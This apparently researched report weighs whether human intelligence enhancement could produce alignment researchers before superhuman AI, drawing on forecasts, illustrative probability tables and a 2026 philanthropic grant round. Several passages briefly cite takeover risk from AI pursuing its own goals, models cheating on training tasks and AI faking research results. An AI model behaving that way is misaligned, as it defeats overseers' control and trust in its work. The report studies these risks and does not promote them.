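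The alternative is to edit stem cells in a dish, where technicians can check the results, throw away damaged cells and edit the good ones again. By early 2025, nobody had managed more than about ten cumulative edits. Human stem cells also lose the ability to form a whole organism when they grow in a dish. In 2023 the biologist Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported that altering a protein called Sox2 largely restored this ability in mouse cells, and many more of the resulting mice survived to adulthood. But some of the cells lost chemical marks that matter for development, and the cells still needed a donor embryo to form the placenta. Nobody had shown that the method could produce a healthy monkey, and Velychko was looking for $4 million to try it in marmosets.

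The 50-point estimate deserves some suspicion, partly because it comes from people who were about to raise money for editing. It also assumes that researchers can identify enough of the variants that cause differences in intelligence, and that the effects of hundreds of edits would simply add up. But the basic comparison with embryo selection is sound, because each extra edit adds something, whereas each extra embryo is less likely than the last to be the best one.

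### A calendar to 2056

Suppose that one of these methods is ready for use in people in 2031, and that the law allows it.

| Step | Year | Could money or AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| The method is ready | 2031 | Yes, although cells and test animals still need time to grow |
| The first children are born | 2032 | No |
| They reach the age of 18 | 2050 | No |
| They start research at 24 | 2056 | Slightly, if they finish their education early |

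The total is 30 years from the end of 2026, and only the first five are laboratory work. If the method were ready today, the first children would be born in 2027 and start research in 2051. On this timeline, funding faster laboratory work could save at most five years.

Money could save more time if the science would otherwise take much longer, and 2031 is probably too early. Branwen wrote in 2016 or 2017 that researchers had begun to talk about making eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells within five or ten years. About a decade later, the forecasters still put a first birth seven years away. The founder of the gene-editing company says that human trials couldn't begin until monkeys made from altered stem cells survived to adulthood as often as other monkeys, which would take well over a year even with fast-growing marmosets. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page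 on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advocates of enhancement admit that they aren't experts in the relevant biotechnology.

If the method would be ready in 2045 with ordinary funding, the first enhanced researchers would start work in 2070. A large programme that finished ten years sooner would bring that forward to 2060. The cost of saving those ten years is hard to estimate. The founder guessed that $50 million could bring eggs from stem cells forward by about a year, and that $1 million to $3 million would be enough to find out whether chromosome selection was promising. Several laboratories could also pursue different methods at once, which would reduce the risk of spending ten years on one that fails.

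AI could help shorten the same part of the timeline. It could look for the genetic variants that cause differences in intelligence, design better editing proteins, and run more experiments with fewer people, though it couldn't speed up cell division, pregnancy or childhood.

The last few years of this timeline are a little more flexible. Benson-Tilsen's 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement puts the built-in delay at 15 or 20 years or more. Von Neumann was doing original mathematics at about 20, and if enhanced people did the same, they would start in 2052. Good AI tutors might help them start that early. But alignment research also requires judgement about where a promising argument might be wrong, and it would be unwise to plan on teenagers having it. Most scientists are still students at 24, so a start at that age, in 2056, already assumes unusually quick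 progress.

These dates apply only to the first children, and there may be very few of them. Benson-Tilsen argues that genetic methods probably don't need a full test of whether the children turn out more intelligent, because billions of living people provide a natural experiment on what genes do. He is probably right about modest gains. But careful parents might want to see how the first children develop before using genomes unlike any that have existed. If most of them waited until those children were ten, large numbers of births would begin in about 2042 and large numbers of researchers would arrive from 2066.

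The number of enhanced children matters because a good alignment researcher needs more than intelligence. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom, creativity and persistence to be even harder to enhance, so some of the children would need to have these qualities by chance. Suppose that 10,000 enhanced children are born each year, that one in ten goes into AI research, and that one in 20 of those has the other qualities. Each year's births would then produce 50 suitable researchers, while a pilot programme of 100 births would probably produce none. These proportions are invented, but they suggest that the date of the first birth is a poor guide to when enhancement would start to help.

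### Routes that do not wait for a childhood

An alignment researcher who became much more capable at 35 could use the gain almost immediately. Benson-Tilsen accepts this argument for adult methods, and writes in the *FAQ* that he would probably join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Without such a project, he expects adult methods to take decades too.

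| Route | Current state | Main obstacle | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult brain editing | Doctors can edit some kinds of cells in patients, but nobody has raised intelligence this way | Delivering edits to enough brain cells, and doing so after the brain has developed | Benson-Tilsen: decades, unless a very large project speeds it up |
| Brain interfaces | Fewer than 10,000 connections | Adding far more connections safely, and finding out how to use them for better thinking | Benson-Tilsen: several steps of more than a year each, and probably decades |
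| Brain emulation | A complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain | Scanning a human brain in enough detail, and working out how its cells behave | Benson-Tilsen: longer than the genetic route. Carlsmith: probably after automated alignment researchers |

Benson-Tilsen advocates enhancement but is sceptical of these particular routes. He and Carlsmith mostly predict the order in which technologies will arrive rather than the years, which is sensible given how little anyone knows. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* includes a table of estimates for the different methods, but he says the entries are guesses. His ceiling of two or three standard deviations for adult brain editing should also be read as a well-informed advocate's guess, since no experiment supports it.

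Edits are harder to deliver to an adult brain than to an embryo. A change made in a fertilised egg passes to every cell in the body, but in an adult the edits must reach a brain of about 86 billion neurons, protected by the skull and a barrier that keeps out most large molecules. Some variants also affect intelligence by guiding the brain's growth in childhood, so changing them in an adult may do nothing. Researchers would need to work out which variants still matter in adulthood, and they have no natural cases to study because nobody naturally acquires a new set of genes as an adult.

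Benson-Tilsen also worries about how slowly researchers would learn from experiments. An edited brain might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking, and each volunteer would supply just one result. IQ tests are also noisy. According to the sceptical essay on embryo selection, one person's scores a month apart differ by 8 points on average, so an 8-point rise in a single volunteer would be weak evidence of a real gain. Researchers would need roughly 30 treated and 30 untreated volunteers to reliably detect an average gain of 7.5 points. A trial of that size is feasible for a drug but much harder for an experimental treatment of a healthy brain.

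This objection is weaker for the large effects that Benson-Tilsen cares about most, because a gain of 30 points would be obvious in a handful of people. But researchers would probably have to find many small improvements before they could combine them into a large one, and a small trial would miss the small ones. Animal studies wouldn't help much, because they can show whether a treatment is safe, but there is no good way to measure gains in something like philosophical reasoning in animals.

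Brain interfaces at least have a commercial industry behind them. In his post for grant applicants, Benson-Tilsen says that Neuralink, which makes brain implants, seems to be growing well as a business, but he doesn't know of a scientific path to much larger numbers of connections. He thinks each tenfold increase may take several years of research. Going from 10,000 connections to a million requires two such increases, which would take eight years at four years each. Only then would researchers learn whether a million connections make anyone cleverer. The connections might mainly let people use a computer faster, which could still help an alignment researcher but wouldn't supply better ideas.

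A less developed idea is to make parts of an adult brain more like a child's. Children learn some things far more easily than adults, partly because their brains still form and remove connections quickly. Researchers might loosen the protein nets that hold mature connections in place, or transplant gene-edited young neurons. Benson-Tilsen is interested but sceptical, because these connections also store a person's memories and personality, and disturbing them on a large scale could cause mental illness.

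Emulated researchers could be fast and numerous, so successful emulation in 2050 might be worth more than thousands of gifted children born in 2032. But the science of emulation is far behind. By 2024, scientists had mapped the brain of a fruit fly, which had about 140,000 neurons, and a human has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, such as how strongly each connection affects the next cell and how that connection changes with experience.

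AI may shorten this route more than the genetic one, because tracing neurons through millions of images is largely a computing task and no step has to wait for a child to grow up. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of adult editing and interfaces. If a large effort made development four times as fast, a 40-year adult programme would take ten years, while a genetic programme with 15 years of laboratory work and 25 years of waiting for children to grow up would still take almost 29. That makes adult methods the better choice for anyone who has a large budget and needs results before about 2050. The choice is harder with a small budget, because the genetic route is slow but reasonably clear, and nobody yet knows whether a large gain in an adult is biologically possible.

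## Whether the failure of AI-assisted alignment leaves enough time

Genetic enhancement needs about thirty years to produce its first researchers. As a hedge, it can work only if AI-assisted alignment fails or goes unused, and nobody builds superhuman AI before about 2056. Multiplying separate estimates of those two probabilities is correct only if they are independent, but failure could make a long wait more or less likely.

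### Why failure tends to leave little time

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He described the current plan for alignment in a November interview, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He expects that better grading, and fixes for models cheating on training tasks, will help for the next few generations. But he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast recursive self-improvement.

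If the plan is AI-assisted alignment, people will find out whether it worked at about the time superintelligence arrives, and a failure then would leave only months for human intelligence enhancement.

Competition makes it hard to gain more time. A company that discovers a problem can stop, but its rivals may not. Christiano also thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, there is a good chance that the system or the methods for building it would leak or be stolen. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, points out that this makes it harder to stop even after developers learn that their systems are dangerous. Developers may also fail to notice the danger, and so not pause. Christiano doubts that present risk assessment is good enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

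Fast AI progress can also cause AI-assisted alignment to fail. If AI goes from expert level to far beyond it within a year, alignment researchers have only that year to use expert-level AI. Because fast progress makes failure more likely, it is more common among futures where AI-assisted alignment fails than among futures in general, and it also leaves too little time for enhancement.

### Why it might leave more

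An early and obvious failure could frighten governments into a pause, especially if an AI did serious, public harm while it was still too weak to take control. Christiano would rather not wait for such a failure. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) quotes him on the AI companies' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." He wants that work to stop until the companies can protect their models and research secrets. This would help alignment, but the pause would probably end long before any enhanced child grew up, because securing a company's computers shouldn't take thirty years.

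The failure of AI-assisted alignment and slow AI progress could also have a common cause. If AI is bad at alignment research because it can't come up with really new ideas, and building superhuman AI requires such ideas, then both kinds of research will stall. AI that fakes its results might also slow progress, because it would waste the time of capability researchers as well as alignment researchers. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed whether misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement. The effect is probably modest, because companies can catch much of the fakery in capability research by testing the finished model, and they have a strong commercial reason to fix it.

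### Time in each world

The balance between these reasons differs from world to world.

Human intelligence enhancement would likely have the least time if AI is capable but untrusted. An AI that can do expert-level alignment research can presumably do expert-level capability research too, so superhuman AI may be close when people begin to distrust the AI they have. Only a decision to stop AI development would leave decades for enhancement, and the response to the July incident suggests that companies would keep building while they tried to fix the fault.

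If AI-assisted alignment fails because AI is weak at conceptual work, the same weakness might also slow capability progress. The record of 2026 suggests that this effect is small, since models improved rapidly at engineering and mathematics while remaining close to chance at choosing between alignment proposals. Progress could still run into a problem that needs new concepts, which people might take decades to find. Having thirty years is therefore slightly more likely in this scenario than in the one where AI isn't trusted.

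Government restrictions on AI limit AI-assisted alignment but also give human intelligence enhancement more time. Many restrictions, however, would be too mild or too short to delay AI long enough for a programme that begins with embryos.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto in November by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen fighting the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development sharply, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. In the interview with Patel, he gave about a one in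 three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

The AI Futures Project published similar forecasts the same week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development, though the team urgently recommends one.

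Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated the company's speed-up at about twofold, wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. They extrapolated from this in several ways, and most of the simple projections put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The projections share much of their evidence, so their agreement adds less confirmation than agreement among independent projections would. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

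Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against plans that work only if AI arrives that soon or only if it arrives later. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, reviewed the evidence that AI was accelerating and found it less decisive than it first looks. Models still struggle with messy real-world tasks, such as running a shop, and he considers the reason one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting.

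Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off a software intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI researchers can keep making large advances with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that they can, and his median date for full automation of work is 2040.

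A median forecast of 2040 for advanced AI counts as sceptical in this debate, but it still leaves little time for enhancement, because a child born in 2032 would be only about eight by then.

### Benson-Tilsen's case against confident short forecasts

Benson-Tilsen has argued for years that nobody has good grounds to be confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon. He uses the term for an AI that can work out how to work things out, and so affect the world as deeply as humanity has. In a 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median arrival date of about 2075. He calls his numbers little more than guesses. If his probabilities are spread evenly over the periods he gives, they imply roughly a three in four chance that AGI still won't exist in 2056.

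The main argument that enough time would remain is that general intelligence probably depends on several deep ideas that nobody has had yet. Such ideas come from a few exceptional thinkers and often build on one another, so hiring more engineers barely speeds up their discovery. Building something also requires positive reasons to expect that the design will work, so the lack of a visible obstacle doesn't show that general intelligence can be built now.

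He also thinks people misread what language models do. A person who talks fluently about an area of mathematics can usually apply its ideas somewhere new. It is unsafe to infer the same of a model trained on a vast amount of text and on tasks with clear scores. When a model does something impressive, people should conclude partly that it is more intelligent than they thought, and partly that the task needed less intelligence than they thought.

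In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated AGI timelines with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that AI companies' existing research would lead to AGI by then. Demski replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on AI having deep creative ideas, because AI could take over the laborious parts of research and free people to have those ideas faster.

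Evidence since then has favoured Demski. The two agreed in 2025 that models did badly at truly new tasks, and Demski complained that when a model was asked to prove a new theorem, the proof usually had a basic logical error hidden in it. Little more than a year later, AI was helping to solve open problems in mathematics, including some posed by Paul Erdős. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everybody, including AI experts, had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Given this progress, Benson-Tilsen's figure of less than 4% by 2030 looks very hard to defend.

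He could answer that proving a known conjecture is different from inventing a concept that mathematicians go on to use, which he has named as a stronger sign of general intelligence. He also doubted that automation would much more than double the speed of research that leads to AGI, which he distinguished from what the AI companies are doing. METR measured the companies' own progress, so its result doesn't strictly refute him. But this defence depends on the companies working on the wrong thing, and it becomes less believable each time their systems do something he would have expected to need new ideas. He hadn't changed his mind by mid-2026, when he said that confident forecasts of short timelines make no sense with or without a pause, though he called a pause important.

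The argument against confidence has held up better than the long forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 that quarter. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. By November, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of that scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large so soon. Forecasts that change this much in a few months don't justify confidence in either 2027 or 2075.

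Enhancement works as a hedge only if there is a real chance that superhuman AI still won't exist in 2056, not just in 2027. That depends mostly on how likely it is to arrive in each year after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then. Demski thinks this yearly chance would fall sharply, because spending on computing can't keep growing as it has and because a failure by 2030 would be evidence against present methods. Suppose the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 is 60%. If the chance in each later year is 3%, the chance of reaching 2056 without it is 0.4 × 0.97<sup>26</sup>, or about 18%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the result is under 3%. (Both yearly figures are invented.) Two people who agree about the years to 2030 can therefore differ by a factor of seven on the chance that enhancement has enough time.

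### A worked example

The inputs below are illustrative. Each world has a probability and a chance that, in that world, thirty years remain before anyone builds superhuman AI. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the main plan fails in that way and still leaves that much time.

| World | Probability | Chance of thirty years | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI untrusted | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| AI weak at conceptual work | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
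| AI restricted | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.40 | | 0.075 |

So there is a 7.5% chance that enhancement arrives in time to be needed, before considering whether it works. The restricted world accounts for more than half of this, though it makes up only a quarter of the failures. Without it, the total is 3.5%.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Input | Value above | Range tried | Total |
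|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI is untrusted | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.065 to 0.095 |
| Chance of thirty years if so | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.057 to 0.095 |
| Probability that AI is weak at conceptual work | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.068 to 0.090 |
| Chance of thirty years if so | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.061 to 0.090 |
| Probability that AI is restricted | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.043 to 0.115 |
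| Chance of thirty years if so | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.045 to 0.105 |

The total is most sensitive to the two inputs for the restricted world, so a funder can learn more about the value of enhancement by asking whether a long pause is likely than by asking exactly how untrustworthy AI will be. If distrust led to a pause more often, shifting 0.05 of probability from the untrusted world to the restricted one, the total would rise to 0.09, even though the main plan would fail just as often.

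But changing one input at a time misses that a person's forecast for AI affects the chance of having thirty years in every world at once. The next table changes the forecast and keeps the probabilities of the three worlds the same. The 2% in its first row is a guess at what somebody who shared the AI Futures Project's expectations might say. The 23% comes from Erdil's median of 2040, assuming the chance is the same every year from now on. This is probably too high, because AI could become dangerous well before it automates all work.

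| Forecast | Thirty years without restrictions | Thirty years with restrictions | Total | Share from the restricted world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 2% | 40% | 0.046 | 87% |
| Values used above | 10% or 15% | 40% | 0.075 | 53% |
| Median of 2040 | 23% | 40% | 0.109 | 37% |
| Benson-Tilsen's | 75% | 75% | 0.300 | 25% |

For anyone who expects AI soon, enhancement is worth pursuing almost only because governments might pause AI development. Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect AI so soon, so he considers enhancement a good investment even if no government ever acts, which is much of the reason he works on it.

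A funder can weight the rows by confidence in each forecast instead of choosing one. With 90% on the very short forecast and 10% on Benson-Tilsen's, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.046 + 0.1 × 0.300, or about 0.071. More than 40% of that comes from Benson-Tilsen's forecast, even though the funder thinks it is probably wrong. Ignoring his forecast because it has fared badly would therefore be a mistake, though 10% may now be too high.

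The thirty years are also a minimum, since they cover only the time until the first enhanced people start work. If those people needed ten more years to solve alignment, the chance of having enough time under a median of 2040 would fall from 23% to about 14%.

### Faster biology and enhanced adults

In his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen pointed out that if only enhanced people can solve alignment in time, producing them a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. AI might help produce them sooner by speeding up laboratory work. But if that work would take only five years without AI, cutting it to one would raise the chance of having enough time from 23% to about 28%, again with a median of 2040. The gain is larger if the science is harder than it looks. If people working without AI wouldn't have a method until 2045, enhanced researchers would start in 2070, and the chance of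 having that long is about 11%. If AI brought the method forward to 2031, the chance would rise to 23%.

AI would probably help biology most in the scenarios that leave the least time. A system that could do fifteen years of genetics research in one or two would likely be very good at AI research as well, which could shorten the time available. A pause would remove that danger, but it would also prevent people from building stronger AI for biology unless the rules made an exception.

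Enhancing adults would change the answer much more because it avoids the wait for children to grow up. Suppose a large programme could deliver an adult method in ten years, and the chance of having ten years is 0.25 if AI is untrusted, 0.35 if it is weak at conceptual work and 0.70 if governments restrict it. With the same probabilities for the three worlds, the total is 0.155, about twice the genetic figure. These inputs are also illustrative, but they imply that an adult method would be the better hedge if it had more than about half the genetic method's chance of producing people who could solve alignment.

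Nobody knows whether a failure of AI-assisted alignment would leave enough time for human intelligence enhancement. Benson-Tilsen puts the maximum gain from adult brain editing well below his target for genetic methods. A smaller gain might still be enough if alignment needs people only slightly better than the best researchers today.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a scenario in which medical technology developed with weaker AI raises people well past Einstein's level. They think even those people probably couldn't solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence fast enough to win a race against competitors who weren't being careful. So adult enhancement shortens the pause that the hedge needs, but doesn't remove the need for one. The Washington Naval Treaty held for almost fifteen years. A pause of that length would leave nearly five years for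 research after a ten-year adult programme, but the oldest children of a genetic programme would still be in primary school when it ended.

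## What one funder pays for: the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 enhancement round

At least one large funder of AI safety is putting some money into enhancement despite the doubts about time. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened its first grant round for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment", with a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn also helped found and fund the Future of Life Institute, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

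The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give away $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds. It allocated $14 million to $28 million of this to its main round, whose past grants have gone mostly to AI safety groups, and split the rest equally between climate change, animal welfare and enhancement. Applications for the enhancement round closed on 8 July. The fund expected to announce the results by the end of November and pay the grants by the end of March 2027. It is unclear whether it announced them on time, so the best guides to what the round will support are the fund's plans, its earlier grants and the stated preferences of one of its evaluators.

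The final sum could well exceed $4 million. According to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every round from late 2022 to 2024 went over its estimate, including a 2024 round on one narrow theme that paid out $4.1 million against an estimate of $1 million to $4 million. For the 2025 round, the fund expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million and recommended $34.3 million.

### How the fund chooses

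Applicants first need a Speculation Grant, a quick award from someone chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. The award guarantees an application a place in the round, and the fund rarely evaluates an application without one. A small group of "recommenders" then compares the applications.

Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. For example, a laboratory's first $200,000 might pay for a badly needed hire and its next $200,000 for equipment it could do without. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, which determine how far he defers to each. Software combines these estimates into suggested grants, and in 2025 Tallinn could adjust the final amounts. He also gives everyone a statement of his priorities, but his choice of which recommenders to trust probably matters as much.

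The process favours projects that one recommender loves over projects that everyone mildly likes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows, for example, that MIRI received $1.6 million. The six recommenders on the main track accounted for only $46,000 of that, and the three on a track about freedom accounted for the rest. In an example closer to enhancement, Ovelle Bio, a company trying to make human eggs from stem cells, received $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly opposed the grant.

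The enhancement round's results will depend heavily on who the recommenders are. Benson-Tilsen, one of the recommenders, has published a list of projects he would like to support. He speaks only for himself, and the others may want quite different things. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sought recommenders who knew about stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain interfaces, and brain preservation and scanning.

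### What the money could buy

Most of Benson-Tilsen's list concerns genetics. He wants better ways to read and edit the chemical marks on DNA that an embryo needs, because he considers this step the main bottleneck. He also wants to fund chromosome engineering, which includes sorting chromosomes, moving them between cells and controlling where a pair of chromosomes swap segments. Related projects would build tiny fluid channels for handling single cells, improve editing tools, or find more genetic variants that affect intelligence.

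For brain interfaces, he mainly wants analysis. He is unsure how more connections would make anyone much smarter, and a careful study of that question would cost far less than a new implant. He is also interested in tests that can detect a real rise in intelligence, which every method for adults would need.

The list also includes questions of policy and ethics: who should govern the technology, how to prevent fraud and misuse, how to make it widely available, and whether enhancement really lowers the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen suspects many of these questions are hard to study until the technology is closer. But he thinks scientists who ignored them would let society down, and would probably fail anyway because they would lose talent, money and the goodwill of regulators.

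His longer list, *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics*, begins with a warning that outsiders will find it hard to speed up reprogenetics, his word for letting parents make genetic choices for their future children. The field draws on several large sciences that already have funding and momentum. His strategy is to find the parts that are advancing well without help and pay for the neglected work that would connect them.

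That strategy suits a small budget. The founder of a gene-editing company guessed that $50 million would save about a year on developing eggs from stem cells. At that rate, $3 million would save about three weeks, which hardly matters in a programme that takes thirty years. But $3 million would cover the founder's highest estimate of the cost of finding out whether chromosome selection is promising, so the round could answer that important question if the estimate is roughly right.

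### Why he prefers large gains

Benson-Tilsen calls a method weak if it adds less than one standard deviation of intelligence (15 IQ points) and strong if it adds more than two and a half. He would welcome a weak method but would rather fund research on strong ones.

Part of his reason is that a large IQ gain can produce as many exceptionally able people as a small one while enhancing far fewer people. In a million people, about 32 have an IQ above 160. If 100,000 of them, chosen at random, gained 7.5 points each, about 20 more would pass 160. Adding 45 points would produce the same increase with only about 130 randomly chosen people. He also believes that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 increases what a person can contribute by much more than going from 100 to 130, though he gives no evidence for this.

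His other main argument is that weak methods aren't much easier to develop than strong ones. The hard part is finding out what raises general intelligence rather than alertness or mood. Embryo selection works because geneticists found variants linked to intelligence, and the same knowledge would support much stronger genetic methods. Stimulants can't be scaled up this way, since doubling the dose doesn't double the benefit. Small effects are also hard to prove, and people often don't bother with them. Many adults, for example, sleep badly even though they know that sleep would help them think.

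These are good arguments for someone who has decades, as Benson-Tilsen thinks he probably does, but they are less convincing for a hedge that may have to work sooner. If superhuman AI is ten years away, seven extra points in a working alignment researcher might help a little, while 45 extra points in a child born in 2032 won't help at all. He acknowledges this drawback of working on genetics, but he doesn't know of a fast method that seems likely to work.

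He is wary of brain emulation mostly because partial success could advance AI. He would want to help an applicant only if they first changed his mind about safety. But his doubts may not keep such work out of the round, because brain scanning is a step towards emulation, the fund wanted a recommender who understood it, and one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to win a grant.

### What private investors already pay for

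Companies have raised far more than the fund plans to spend. By 2025, Nucleus Genomics had raised about $32 million for genetic testing, which includes embryo screening. Conception, which is also trying to make human eggs from stem cells, had raised about $40 million, and Preventive, which is studying whether heritable editing can safely prevent disease, had raised $30 million. Their combined total is about 25 times the top of the fund's planned range, though they raised it over several years. Brain interfaces attract much larger sums. Neuralink raised $650 million in a single round in June 2025.

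A grant-maker needs to know what these companies will leave undone. Benson-Tilsen compares what people will build for other reasons, such as treating infertility or paralysis, with what large gains in intelligence would require. Grants do the most good where there is a small gap between the two, because a grant speeds up very little if there is no gap, and a few million dollars won't close an enormous one.

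| Work | Who pays already | What a grant could add |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic scores for intelligence | Embryo-screening companies | Scores that outside scientists can check |
| Eggs from stem cells | Fertility companies such as Conception | Tests of whether cells stay healthy through many rounds of selection |
| Embryo editing | Preventive, and Nucleus through its support for the Columbia research | Methods for making hundreds of edits |
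| Chromosome selection | Almost nobody | The first experiments |
| Brain interfaces | Neuralink and its competitors | Studies of whether more connections would raise intelligence |
| Policy and ethics | Companies with a stake in the answer | Independent work |

Private investment therefore covers much of the early genetic work and almost all of the engineering for brain interfaces. It covers much less of the work needed to turn a fertility treatment into a way of producing extraordinary researchers, because an infertile couple needs only one healthy egg and no customer is asking for fifteen generations of laboratory selection. Philanthropists also have more to fund because the United States bans federal funding for research that destroys human embryos.

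By default, grant recipients must publish what they develop under open licences, so other laboratories can build on it. A company whose investors expect to own its discoveries might refuse the money for that reason, but a university group probably wouldn't.

Some of the people who say this work is neglected are also asking for donations. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen helps to run, calls the deliberate acceleration of strong reprogenetics "very neglected". Benson-Tilsen reported on the project's funding page, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, that he had raised nothing and was living on his savings. That is decent evidence that few donors were paying for his kind of organising. It is weaker evidence that the laboratory science is neglected, because a company with a different goal may be doing the same experiment.

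### The round beside other safety funding

The round is small compared with philanthropic spending on AI safety. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024. Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025. Both totals include causes other than AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in early 2025 for technical AI safety research alone. Philanthropists probably spend more than $100 million a year on AI safety, so the enhancement round would be at most a few percent of that.

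The fund plans to give about a tenth of its money to enhancement, though the share could be anywhere from 5% to 18%, depending on where each round falls in its range. This does not mean that Tallinn gives the hedge a weight of 10%.

The $2 million to $4 million budget for human enhancement looks more like a standard amount for trying something new than an estimate of the cause's value. Climate change, animal welfare and the main round's two specialised tracks, on freedom and fairness, have the same budget, and five such different causes would be unlikely to get the same figure if someone had worked out the value of each. The fund also describes the themes as a way to reach projects that its earlier rounds may have missed.

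The round also has aims that have nothing to do with alignment. The organisers introduce the theme with the examples of clothing, antibiotics and eyeglasses. They discuss the danger that AI could replace humanity, but they present enhancement as a way for people to "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically". This is a different goal from producing researchers who can solve alignment, and someone who thought alignment was already solved could still support it. On the *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application*, applicants state whether they hope to improve people cognitively, emotionally, physically or socially. They also name a milestone for the next 12 months, which is easier for a company with a product than for a laboratory working on a thirty-year problem. If only a third of the round's money went to projects that might lead to large gains in intelligence,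 those projects would receive about 3% of the fund's planned spending.

Tallinn's other grants fit the idea of a hedge somewhat better. He funds groups that campaign for limits on AI, including MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, and enhancement would probably need such limits to arrive in time. He has also said that his AI forecasts are quite uncertain, which is a sensible reason to fund some work that would help only if AI comes late. But the recommenders have so much influence over individual grants that he may not have chosen this combination deliberately.

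The $667,000 for Ovelle may be better evidence than the whole 2026 round, although it was only 2% of the 2025 total. The money for the enhancement round is reserved, so applicants compete only with one another. Ovelle competed with AI safety organisations for funds that Tallinn called "ridiculously contested", and it received more than METR's $548,000. The recommenders may still have thought METR more valuable, because they were judging what additional money would achieve and METR may have had other donors. But at least one of them preferred to give several hundred thousand dollars to a fertility company rather than add it to the grants for AI safety groups.

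## How large a share of a safety budget enhancement justifies

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give about a tenth of its 2026 funding to enhancement, but probably nobody calculated that share from the value of the cause. To calculate such a share, a funder would need to estimate what extra money does for each line of work and have a rule for comparing the results.

### The rule for dividing a budget

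The next dollar should go wherever it adds most to the chance of a good outcome. As a line of work gets more money, its best opportunities run out and its next dollar adds less. A funder who follows this rule ends up with several lines of work whose next dollars are equally valuable, and no other division of the money does better.

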